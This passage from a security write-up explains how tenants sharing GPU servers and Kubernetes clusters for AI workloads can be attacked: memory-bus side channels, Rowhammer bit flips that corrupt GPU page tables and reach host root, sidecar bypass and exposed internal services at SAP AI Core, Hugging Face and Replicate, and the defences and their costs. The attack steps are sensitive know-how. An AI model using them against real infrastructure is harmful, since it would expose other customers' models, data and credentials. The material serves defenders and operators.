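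The attacker could sometimes also tell whether the model had refused a request, because a refusal is often much shorter than an answer. Accuracy was 95.5% on a small Qwen model. On a larger one, accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The method was unreliable on a Llama model and revealed nothing about a Mistral model, which answered the prohibited requests at full length.

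The leak reliably carried 20 bit/s when used as a covert channel. A 50-character password would take 20 seconds to send at that rate, but a 100 MB model would take 15 months.

Several conditions limit the attack on real services:

- The victim has to write to main memory steadily. A vLLM server that moved its stored intermediate results to main memory did not leak in any of four configurations, even with 48 requests at once, probably because it wrote in short bursts.
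- Requests have to come one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart. With two answers in progress at once, the attacker could no longer separate them.
- The server's main memory already has to be under load for the signal to be strong enough, although the attacker can create this load.

Song and colleagues report that a leak requires at least about 2 GB/s of sustained writes. But on another machine they detected a model that wrote less than 1 GB/s, so 2 GB/s is not a safe limit.

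The leak worked across processes, containers and Unix accounts. The researchers did not test virtual machines, but passthrough relies on the same IOMMU translation, so a virtual machine might not stop the leak either. When the researchers published, they were still planning to notify the hardware and cloud vendors.

A victim can hide its footprint by constantly accessing extra memory. With 256 MB of padding, even an attacker who retrained the classifier did no better than guessing, but the researchers did not measure how much this slows a real model server. Placing the tenants on different memory controllers nearly removed the signal. In a server with two processors, each processor normally has its own memory controllers, so the operator could give each tenant the GPUs and memory attached to one processor. Kubernetes can allocate a single pod's processor cores, memory and GPUs from the same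 half of the machine, but it does not reserve that half for one tenant.

### Reserving a node for one tenant

Giving each tenant a separate node removes both leaks, as long as the node is a whole physical machine. In many clusters, a node is a virtual machine with, say, four of a server's eight GPUs. Two tenants with such "dedicated" nodes may still share a board and a memory controller. The Kubernetes API will not necessarily show this, so a customer who rents nodes has to ask the provider.

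Kubernetes does not reserve nodes for tenants by default. To reserve a node, the operator gives it a label, such as the tenant's name, and a taint. The taint stops the scheduler from placing a pod on the node unless the pod's specification includes a matching toleration. The tenant's pods get this toleration and a node selector, which restricts them to nodes with the right label. Without the selector, they could end up on a shared node, because a toleration only permits a pod to use the reserved one.

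Many clusters already taint their GPU nodes, but usually only to keep out pods that don't need a GPU. Every tenant's GPU pods tolerate that taint, so it does not separate tenants.

Tenants write their own pod specifications, and the scheduler does not check whether a tenant is entitled to the tolerations in them. A hostile tenant who learns the victim's taint and label can copy both. The operator therefore needs admission rules. Kubernetes includes two admission plugins for this, both off by default. One forces a node selector on every pod in a namespace, and the other limits which tolerations the pods may have. Kyverno can enforce the same rules.

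The rules also have to cover less obvious ways around them. A pod's specification can name a node directly, which bypasses the scheduler and therefore the usual kind of taint. The two plugins read their settings from the namespace, so a tenant who can edit those settings can lift the restriction. An attacker who has escaped onto a node might try to change that node's label to the victim's, so that the victim's next pod starts there. Kubernetes reserves a prefix for labels that a node's own kubelet cannot change, and labels that separate tenants should use it.

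### How an attacker lands beside a chosen victim

On a cluster without reserved nodes, an attacker may be able to request the same node as the victim. A Kubernetes feature called pod affinity lets a pod ask to run on the same node as pods with a certain label. The request can refer to pods in other namespaces unless the operator forbids it with a quota, and labels such as the name of a popular model server are easy to guess.

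Otherwise the attacker can rely on numbers. Suppose the victim is on one of 20 nodes, all with free GPUs, and the scheduler places each new pod at random. An attacker who starts ten pods has a chance of

1 − (19/20)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of getting at least one onto the victim's node, and can delete the others and try again. Real schedulers do not choose at random. Operators of GPU clusters often tell theirs to fill partly used nodes first, to keep whole nodes free for large jobs, which makes it more likely that a new pod will land beside somebody. The attacker still has to recognise the right node, perhaps by sending the victim's service a request and watching for a timing signal. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite three studies, the oldest from 2009, in which researchers worked out how to get onto the same machine as a target in a public cloud.

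### What dedicated nodes cost

Suppose three tenants need 5, 3 and 6 GPUs, each node has eight, and each tenant's GPUs must be on one node. If tenants can share nodes, two nodes are enough, because the first two tenants fill one and the third uses the other. If each tenant must have its own node, they need three.

| | Nodes | GPUs in use | Idle GPUs | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nodes | 2 | 14 | 2 | 87.5% |
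| Dedicated nodes | 3 | 14 | 10 | 58% |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra node costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

For a tenant who needs g GPUs, the number of idle GPUs on dedicated eight-GPU nodes is

8 × ⌈g/8⌉ − g,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is never more than seven, so the relative cost depends mostly on the tenant's size. A tenant who needs 61 GPUs occupies eight nodes and leaves three GPUs idle, under 5% of the total. A tenant who needs one GPU leaves seven idle and in effect pays for eight.

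Separating tenants by processor instead of by node would free a little capacity in the example. If each processor has four GPUs, the tenants need two, one and two processors. They still occupy three machines, but one processor with four GPUs is free for a fourth tenant. This separation addresses only the leak through main memory, so the operator would also have to separate the tenants on NVLink.

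An operator can reduce the waste by buying some machines with fewer GPUs, or by letting a tenant run its own low-priority jobs on its idle GPUs. Lending those GPUs to another tenant overnight would bring back the problem of two tenants sharing a machine. Whenever a node passes to a new tenant, the operator should clear its GPUs and reinstall the node, in case the previous tenant had gained control of the host.

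Large training customers usually fill whole machines, so a dedicated node costs them little extra. For a small customer with one GPU, the leaks through NVLink and main memory hardly justify paying for seven more. A virtual machine with a passthrough GPU costs far less and protects that customer against container escape, which is a much more serious danger. The leaks matter more to a customer who keeps part of its model in main memory and has to hide when the model is working and how long its answers are. Even then, moving to a GPU with enough memory for the whole model may be cheaper than renting the rest of the machine.

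## Bit flips in GPU memory: from GPUHammer to GPUThor

A tenant can sometimes use a technique called Rowhammer to change data in GPU memory without permission to write to it. The tenant's program accesses its own memory so rapidly that it disturbs the memory chip and flips nearby bits. The first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU ruined the accuracy of machine-learning models. Later attacks gave an ordinary CUDA program control of the GPU's memory and then of the host. If pods are ordinary containers, giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't prevent a host takeover, because the attacker can reach the host from a GPU that nobody else is using.

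All the successful attacks so far have been on cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation GPUs. The main data-centre GPUs, such as the A100, H100 and B200, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nobody has yet demonstrated the attack on one.

### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read anything in a row, the chip has to activate the whole row. The charge in each cell slowly leaks, so the GPU refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

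Activating a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their charge leak faster. If a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues report that flipping a bit took about 139,000 activations on DDR3, an older type of main memory, about 10,000 on its successor, DDR4, and about 11,000 on most of the GDDR6 cards they tested.

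Memory chips have a defence called Target Row Refresh, which looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

### What error-correcting memory can repair

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits that the GPU calculates from the data. When the GPU reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which one, and the GPU corrects it. If two have flipped, the GPU can detect the error but not locate the flipped bits. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip of a different bit. The GPU then flips that correct bit, reports a successful repair and continues with bad data.

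NVIDIA does not publish the details of its error-correcting code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from their experiments in *GPUThor* that it uses eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data. A standard code needs nine check bits to detect every double flip in 16 bytes, so NVIDIA's code may miss some double flips or work differently from what they inferred.

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on the 48 GB RTX A6000, and can slow programs by up to 10%. It is off by default on workstation cards with GDDR6. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

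### GPUHammer: one wrong bit in a model

The first attack, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, July 2025), flipped only eight bits across four memory banks of an A6000, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. But a single flip in the right place can ruin a model because of how computers store fractional numbers.

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, five bits of which form an exponent that sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

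2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation. With one such flip, Lin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of five well-known image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

GPUHammer assumes that the attacker and the victim share a GPU, for example through time-slicing, and that ECC is off. The attacker looks for weak cells in their own memory, then tries to get the victim's weights placed there. The attack could damage a model but not read its weights. An operator would probably notice the damage quickly, because the model's answers would become useless.

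### Corrupting the GPU's page tables

At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, three teams presented attacks on the GPU's page tables instead of a victim's weights. These tables map each program's virtual addresses to physical memory and keep one CUDA program out of another's memory. The driver stores them in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can change them.

The attacker finds a weak cell, then causes the driver to put one of the attacker's page tables there. A bit flip in a table entry changes the physical address it points to. If the new address contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and use it to read and write any part of the GPU's memory.

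Few flips are suitable for this. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, a flip is useful in only 16 of the 128 bits in a table entry. The weak cell must also be where the driver will put a page table next to memory that the attacker can access. Of the flips they found, 9.2% were usable, so an attacker needs many flips to find a usable one quickly.

*GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) attacks the page directory, the level above the page tables. A bit flip there can make the GPU use a forged page table that the attacker has written in ordinary memory. The paper also reports over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

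GPUBreach stole secret keys from another tenant's program that used NVIDIA's cryptography library, and read the weights of another tenant's language model, both on a time-sliced GPU. The timing attacks between tenants recovered neither keys nor weights. Lin and colleagues also changed one instruction in the NVIDIA library that models use for matrix calculations, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the cause, because the attack leaves them intact.

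### From the GPU to the host

A page table entry also specifies whether an address is in GPU memory or the computer's main memory. An attacker who can edit the table can therefore make the GPU read or write main memory unless the IOMMU blocks it. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings.

With the IOMMU off, Hu and colleagues could read and write all of the host's main memory after an average of 63 seconds, not counting the earlier search for weak cells. GeForge went on to gain root on the host. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer does not give the attacker a root shell. This is true only of the demonstration, which read and changed another program's secret. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory can also gain root by changing the kernel's record of which account a program runs under.

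GPUBreach gained root on the host with the IOMMU enabled. The driver and the GPU exchange data through buffers in main memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to them. The driver trusts the data in these buffers. By corrupting it, Lin and colleagues made the driver write out of bounds in the host kernel's memory, and used that to take control. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News (2026) that this has "serious implications for cloud AI infrastructure".

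The GPUBreach threat model includes containers that share a GPU under Kubernetes, but the attack on the host doesn't need a second tenant. A malicious pod with exclusive use of an A6000 could take over the node and then reach pods on the node's other GPUs. The system-call filter does little to stop this attack, because the dangerous data reaches the driver from the GPU instead of through a system call.

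NVIDIA could fix the driver bugs that GPUBreach used, but an attacker with control of the GPU's memory could look for others. Every buffer that the GPU can write to and the driver trusts is a possible target.

### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat ECC

ECC corrected all the flips these attacks produced, because no two were in the same protected block. GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, produces far more flips. It concentrates more accesses on the rows beside the target without triggering the chip's own defence.

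| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The number of bit flips varies a lot from card to card. Hu and colleagues tested 16 vulnerable A6000s and found between 233 and 4,051 flips per GB, with an average of 1,032.

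The higher rate makes the attack much faster when ECC is off. On the A6000, finding a usable flip and corrupting the page tables took almost 22 hours with the GPUHammer method and about one minute with GPUThor.

It also makes double flips likely. If n flips land at random among W blocks of 16 bytes, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² ÷ (2 × W).

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, and GPUThor flipped an average of 14,311 bits per bank. The formula predicts about 12 double flips per bank, and Lin and colleagues found 13. At GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the formula predicts one double flip in about four million banks. ECC therefore worked well against the early attacks only because they flipped so few bits.

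With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks across the four cards. Both triple flips were on the A5000.

### What happened with ECC switched on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the provider of the other three cards did not let them enable it. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000.

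An uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. GPUThor caused about one an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the GPU is out of service for

0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time, where 1.02 is the average number of hours between errors. Any tenant who shares the card also loses the work in progress.

An attacker can do more than crash the GPU, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error. During that time, a program can still use the corrupted page table. With the IOMMU off, Lin and colleagues gained root on the host in under a millisecond and kept it after the GPU program crashed. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

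With the IOMMU on, 10 milliseconds was too short for the GPUBreach method, so the researchers used the error that ECC had missed. The GPU had treated this triple flip as a single flip and "corrected" it wrongly. Because the GPU did not crash, they had time to attack the driver and gain root. Preparation took about four days, mostly to find usable flips without crashing the GPU, and the final stage took under two minutes.

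This is the most serious result, because ECC and the IOMMU were both on, but it depends on a single error on one card. The attacker also had the GPU to themselves, which made it easier to predict where the driver would put its page tables. However, the researchers searched only four of the card's 384 banks, and an attacker who rents a card for weeks has time to search more. The A5000 also seems considerably more vulnerable.

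### HBM and newer memory

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on an A30, which uses an older form of HBM, and found no flips. It also failed on several cards from the newer Ada generation, including the L4 and L40, which cloud providers often use for inference. Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, although 16 of their 17 older A6000s were vulnerable. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers have failed to compromise cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory.

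The type of memory alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. The A10, a data-centre card, has GDDR6 memory and a GPU chip from the same family as the A5000's, but GPUThor found no flips on it. The memory chips on the two cards may have different defences.

A failed test does not prove that a card is safe, because the result depends on the method. On one A6000, the GPUHammer method produced 22 flips and GPUThor produced 57,247 in the same number of banks. The tests on other cards were also smaller, covering only 1 GB of memory each. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, so HBM is not immune in principle. But nobody has published a way to do this with a program on a data-centre GPU.

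The GPUHammer project's website lists the H100 and the RTX 5090 as not currently affected. Their newer memory has on-die ECC, which corrects errors inside the memory chip before the GPU receives the data. This makes attacks harder, but Rowhammer attacks have flipped bits in DDR5, the main memory of current servers, despite its on-die ECC.

Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also normally respond to an uncorrectable error by stopping only the program that encountered it, so other tenants keep running. This would limit the damage from deliberate crashes but would not help against a triple flip that ECC fails to detect.

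For a cluster of H100s, Rowhammer is therefore a much smaller concern today than a bug in the GPU driver or the Container Toolkit. It is more pressing for universities, smaller cloud providers and companies that put workstation cards in their servers to save money. These operators also often share cards between users, because their workloads are small.

### What NVIDIA and the cloud providers did

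After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable system-level ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The GPU itself applies this ECC, but an administrator has to enable it on workstation cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards that support on-die ECC use it automatically.

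NVIDIA broadened its advice in August 2026, after the GPUThor researchers reported their attack. According to a summary of the new notice by OSG (2026), the research computing consortium, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but now says to combine it with the IOMMU and to check that the IOMMU restricts what the GPU can reach. NVIDIA also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors, and reviewing which users share a GPU.

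A driver update alone cannot fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. NVIDIA says in its notice that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated attack on the host. That claim is reasonable for the attack that uses the 10-millisecond window, but GPUBreach and the triple flip both got past the IOMMU. GPUThor has no CVE number, so security scanners that search for known CVEs may miss vulnerable cards.

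The large cloud providers have said little in public. The GPUBreach researchers informed Google, AWS and Microsoft, and Google paid them a $600 reward. Heise online compares this with the $43,000 that Google sometimes pays for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser, and concludes that Google does not consider the danger very high. The reward may also be small because of which GPUs Google rents out, since an attack on the A6000 matters little to a provider that doesn't offer it.

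Customers of smaller providers may have less protection. ECC was off on the three cards that the GPUThor researchers rented, and they reported this to the provider, but a customer who rents such a card may not be able to turn ECC on. Before running sensitive work with a smaller provider, customers can ask whether ECC and the IOMMU are on and whether other tenants' containers run on the same machine.

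### Why an operator should watch the error counts

ECC records the errors it corrects, so it can help detect an attack that it cannot stop. On the A6000, GPUThor flipped about 1,080 bits for every double flip, so an attacker looking for a double flip with ECC on will usually cause many single flips first. Memory also has occasional errors without any attack, but a sudden rise in corrected errors while one tenant's program is running is a strong reason to investigate.

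The operator should respond to the first sharp rise in the count of corrected errors, not wait for a large total. According to Lin and colleagues, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing. An undetected triple flip may also add only one to the count.

Uncorrectable errors leave a clearer record. After each one, the GPU marks the affected row for replacement with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and a ninth error sets a failure flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. GPUThor triggered this flag on the A6000 within 18 hours. A provider that assumes the card is faulty and replaces it could give the attacker a new one, so the operator should first check which pods were running when the errors occurred.

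On a shared GPU, the error count alone may not show which tenant is causing the errors. The operator can stop new pods from starting on the node and move the existing tenants to separate GPUs. If the errors recur on one tenant's new GPU, faulty memory is an unlikely explanation. Because an attacker may already have root on the old node, the operator should also reinstall it and replace any credentials that were stored there.

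### Repairing the hardware and separating the tenants

The researchers agree that a lasting fix has to come from the hardware. One proposal is stronger ECC that can repair several flips at once, but it would take up more memory and could slow the GPU further. Another is to count how often a program activates each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Memory manufacturers have agreed on a standard for this in DDR5, but GPUHammer says that GDDR6 would need a redesign to support it.

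A related feature, Refresh Management, gives memory chips extra time to refresh rows when a bank is busy. Some GPUs already use it, but *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates side-channel attacks on GPU memory that exploit it. This defence against bit flips can therefore help an attacker spy on another tenant's activity.

NVIDIA could also change the driver so that it never puts page tables beside memory that a program controls and places them less predictably, as Hu and colleagues suggest. To keep them apart, the driver would have to account for the chip's physical layout, because rows with consecutive addresses are not always next to each other. These changes would protect the page tables but not another tenant's model weights, which GPUHammer attacked directly.

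Until such fixes arrive, an operator with affected cards should switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, and should not let unrelated tenants share a card. Separate containers are not enough for tenants who do not trust each other. Passing a card through to a virtual machine should protect them much better, because the driver that GPUBreach attacks would run inside the attacker's own virtual machine.

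## SAP AI Core: from one customer's training job to the whole cluster

A tenant with its own virtual machine and GPU is still connected to the cluster's network and usually has some credentials for other services. In 2024, researchers at Wiz started as an ordinary customer of SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, and gained administrator rights over its Kubernetes cluster. They exploited gaps in the rules on which programs may connect to each other and what each account may do, without needing a bug in a GPU, driver or container runtime.

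### Which pods can reach each other

Pods can connect to each other, even across namespaces, unless a NetworkPolicy blocks it. Without such a policy, a tenant who runs hostile code can scan the network for internal services that the operator didn't intend customers to see.

A Kubernetes network policy selects a group of pods by their labels and lists the connections they may accept or open. Pods that no policy selects accept connections from anyone. Kubernetes only stores the policy, and the network plugin, the software that connects the pods (Cilium, for example), has to enforce it. Some plugins don't, and Kubernetes gives no error, so it is worth trying a forbidden connection to see whether it fails.

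NetworkPolicy controls traffic by address and port, and it doesn't encrypt anything. A service mesh adds finer control by putting a proxy, a program that relays traffic, into each pod as an extra container called a sidecar. Rules in the pod's network settings redirect all traffic through the proxy, which can encrypt it, check the identity of the program at the other end, and refuse requests that the operator has not allowed. Istio, a widely used service mesh, runs its sidecar in the same pod as the program whose traffic it controls, which mattered at SAP.

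### What a pod's credentials allow

A program has to identify itself to the API server to read or change anything in the cluster. Pods do this with a service account, an account for software instead of people. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for such an account into every pod, and anyone who steals the token can act as that account.

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what the account may do. A role lists permitted actions, such as viewing or deleting pods, and a binding grants the role to an account, in one namespace or across the cluster. The built-in role cluster-admin permits everything.

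Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. An account that can create pods in a namespace can usually read every Secret there, even if its role doesn't mention Secrets, because it can start a pod that loads them.

Nodes also have credentials. On a public cloud, a machine gets them from the metadata service, which issues temporary keys for the machine's own cloud account from a fixed internal address. A pod's requests leave through its node, so the metadata service can't distinguish them from the node's own requests. Unless the operator has blocked pods from reaching the service, a tenant can use a pod to get the node's keys.

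### Getting past the mesh

SAP is a German business software company. Many customers connect its AI Core service to their databases and cloud storage, so the service holds the access keys to both. In July 2024, Wiz's *SAPwned* described how Wiz researchers gained access to those keys.

An AI Core customer describes a training job in a workflow file, and the service starts a pod for it. Like any customer, the researchers could therefore run any code in their pod. An Istio sidecar blocked nearly all of the pod's network access, and an admission controller rejected the dangerous settings they tried, such as running as root.

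The admission controller missed two settings. The first lets the containers in a pod see each other's processes. The researchers used it to take a token for Istio's central server from the sidecar, and with that token they learned a good deal about the internal network. The second sets the user account a container runs under. SAP's controller blocked root but allowed every other account, including the one Istio's proxy uses. Istio must exempt that account from its redirection rules, because the proxy's own outgoing traffic would otherwise loop back into the proxy. When the researchers ran their code under the same account, its traffic also skipped the proxy.

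The missing control was a network restriction outside the tenant's pod. Banning the two settings blocks two ways around the sidecar, but the sidecar still runs in the same pod as the code it is supposed to restrict. A NetworkPolicy would have been harder to get around, because the network plugin normally enforces it on the node, where a tenant who hasn't escaped the container can't interfere. Kata Containers would not have helped much, because the sidecar would have been in the same virtual machine as the attacker.

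### Internal services that asked for no login

Once they had access to the internal network, the researchers found a server running Loki, a program that collects logs. Anyone on the network could read its full configuration without logging in, including the AWS keys it used to store the logs. The keys gave access to a large collection of logs from AI Core's services and from customers' pods. According to Wiz, SAP does not regard the service logs as sensitive. Even behind a login, a configuration page shouldn't contain working keys.

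They also found six shared file stores on AWS with code and training data, separated only into folders by customer ID. The stores required no login, so anyone who could reach them over the network could read and edit the files.

The most damaging find was Tiller, the server half of an old version of Helm, a tool that installs software packages on Kubernetes. Tiller too accepted commands from anyone. By querying it, the researchers obtained credentials for SAP's internal image registry and its store of software builds. The credentials allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the images that AI Core runs. Requiring a login would have prevented this, as would upgrading Helm, whose developers removed Tiller in version 3, in 2019, and ended support for version 2 a year later.

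Tiller could also install packages, using its own service account's permissions. The researchers had it install a package that started a pod with the cluster-admin role. RBAC should have been the last barrier. If it had limited Tiller's account to the few namespaces Tiller served, the researchers could have damaged those namespaces but not taken over the cluster.

With administrator access, the researchers could enter other customers' pods and read the Secrets in the cluster. They demonstrated this by reading the Secrets of their own AI Core account, and got its keys to AWS, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub, a public image registry, in plain text. A real attacker could have taken the same kinds of keys from other customers and used them to enter those customers' cloud accounts outside AI Core. The cluster held long-lived keys for many customers, so temporary credentials, each valid for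 one job, would have left much less to steal.

SAP had built one strong barrier and treated everything behind it as trusted. Wiz thinks that requiring logins on the internal services could have kept this to a minor incident, which seems right for the file stores and Tiller.

Wiz reported the flaws to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first on 16 February and replaced the exposed credentials, but on 28 February Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP finished fixing all the flaws on 15 May. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised and that SAP acknowledged the research on its website.

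### Hugging Face: a pod with its node's identity

SAP AI Core was the third service in a series of Wiz investigations. The first was Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, which also runs uploaded models so visitors can try them.

Wiz researchers altered the pickle file in a copy of GPT-2, a language model, so that loading the file ran their code. Hugging Face scans such files and labels the dangerous ones, but it still ran them. When the researchers sent a question to their uploaded model, they got control of a pod in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS. From inside the pod, they queried the metadata service, received the node's cloud credentials, and exchanged them for a Kubernetes token with the rights of a node. With that token they could list the cluster's pods and read Secrets.

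The cluster failed to keep the pod's identity separate from the node's. Kubernetes normally lets a node read only the Secrets that its own pods use, but on a shared node those pods can belong to several customers. Wiz recommends an AWS setting that limits how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can travel. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the node but expires before reaching an ordinary pod.

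A separate flaw affected Spaces, the Hugging Face service that hosts customers' applications. The running applications were well isolated, so the researchers put their code into the step that builds the container image. From there they could reach an internal registry that also held other customers' images. As with Tiller, nobody had limited who could write to the registry, so the researchers could overwrite any of those images.

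Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues and tightened the separation between the areas that run models. It still accepts pickle files because many researchers use them, but it steers users towards Safetensors, a format that holds only data and can't run code.

### Replicate: a shared network inside the pod

Replicate, which runs customers' models for a fee, had already blocked the attack paths that worked at Hugging Face and SAP. The researchers' container ran in a pod with no service account and no special access to the node. However, the researchers had root inside the container and permission to capture and alter raw network traffic.

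Containers in a pod share one network, even if they can't see each other's processes. The researchers noticed an open connection that none of their programs had made. It belonged to a second container, where Replicate ran the director, a trusted program that passed instructions to the model. The connection was unencrypted and led to a database with a queue of requests from many customers.

The researchers didn't have the database password, but the director had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its open connection, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*. They tested this on a request from another of their own accounts. They changed the address to which Replicate sent updates about that request, then received both the prompt and the answer. They also showed that they could alter the answer.

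In this case, the separation failed between the customer's container and the provider's, inside one pod. According to Replicate's account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, the company knew that its internal traffic needed encryption but believed that network isolation gave it time to add it. It had overlooked that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the models' raw network rights, and by 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from model pods. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Many customers still shared a single queue, though, and Ben Sasson (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describes how Wiz reached it again through a container escape.

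SAP and Replicate made much the same mistake by putting a trusted program with valuable credentials in a pod with a container that ran untrusted code. Kubernetes treats the containers in a pod as parts of one application and isn't designed to protect them from each other.

### ingress-nginx: the same weakness in a standard component

SAP's exposed Tiller server was one company's oversight, but a similar weakness disclosed in March 2025 affected software that over 40% of Kubernetes clusters used.

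An ingress controller routes traffic from outside the cluster to the right pods. Tenants describe the routes they want in Ingress objects, and the controller turns these into settings for a web server. ingress-nginx, which the Kubernetes project itself maintained, uses nginx as the web server. By default, ingress-nginx can read every Secret in the cluster.

Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) announced fixes for five flaws. Four of them let a specially written Ingress object make nginx misbehave, for instance by revealing Secrets. On their own, these four posed a limited danger because few accounts may create Ingress objects. The fifth, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let any program on the pod network bypass that restriction by sending a malicious object directly to the ingress-nginx admission component, which tests proposed objects before the cluster accepts them. A single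 hostile pod with no credentials therefore had a good chance of taking over the cluster.

Wiz's *IngressNightmare* found over 6,500 clusters that also exposed the vulnerable component to the internet, some of them at Fortune 500 companies. Operators could install the fix or switch the component off. A working NetworkPolicy that let only the API server connect to the component would have blocked connections from tenants' pods.

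The Kubernetes developers retired Ingress NGINX in March 2026, and it no longer receives fixes. One or two people had maintained it in their spare time. In January, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) had warned that about half of cloud native environments still relied on it, and that anyone who kept using it would be open to attack.

The warning soon proved justified when, on 18 November, Ohfeld and Schwartz (2026), in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX*, disclosed two critical flaws in nginx itself. Under certain conditions, an outsider can use them to run code on a server with HTTP/2 switched on. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes*, reports that nginx has a fix, but that an ordinary nginx update does not reach the copy inside ingress-nginx. Martin Ehrnst, a consultant who has moved several clusters off ingress-nginx, advises everyone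 still using it to turn HTTP/2 off at once.

Some vendors have kept patching their own copies of Ingress NGINX. Microsoft promised critical fixes only through November 2026 in its *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on and Ingress-NGINX* (2025), and Rancher offers patched versions only to commercial customers, according to its *Guide to Ingress NGINX Retirement*. Everyone else has to move to another controller, and none is a direct replacement.

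### Clusters that anyone could log in to

An attacker with a valid credential can skip all of these steps. In autumn 2025 GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searched public code on GitHub and public images on Docker Hub for Kubernetes credentials and tested every one it found. The credentials gave access to 44 live clusters. McDaniel (2026) repeated the figure in *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* in October 2026, when the scan was a year old.

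Only four of the clusters had more than ten nodes, although one had over 200. Many of the others may have been tests, and GitGuardian doesn't say how many ran machine learning. The more worrying finding is that about 30% of the clusters had been exposed for over two years. Owners had removed only a tenth of the leaked credentials from the places where they first appeared. Removing a credential doesn't help unless the owner also revokes it, since someone may have copied it.

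Current versions of Kubernetes give pods short-lived service-account tokens, but old tokens and those that administrators create by hand can stay valid for years. GitGuardian's statement that service-account tokens never expire by default is true only of the older kind. The working tokens in the scan came almost entirely from Docker Hub, probably because automated builds had packed them into images.

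One such token gave access to a cluster whose Secrets included registry credentials, and those credentials gave access to private images and private GitHub organisations. Across the whole scan, leaked registry credentials gave access to 730 private code repositories. In the first quarter of 2026, GitGuardian found nearly 2,000 new Kubernetes leaks on GitHub, and roughly 550 of them (28%) were valid when they appeared.

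### Why public serving and training should not share a cluster

Unlike a serving cluster, a training cluster doesn't have to accept requests from strangers, but it holds more that is worth stealing: datasets, unreleased models, source code, and credentials for the data sources. If one cluster handles both training and serving, a flaw in the public part can expose everything in the private part. For example, an intruder who took over ingress-nginx could read the training team's Secrets as well as the model server's, even if they were in separate namespaces, because the controller's default permissions cover the whole cluster.

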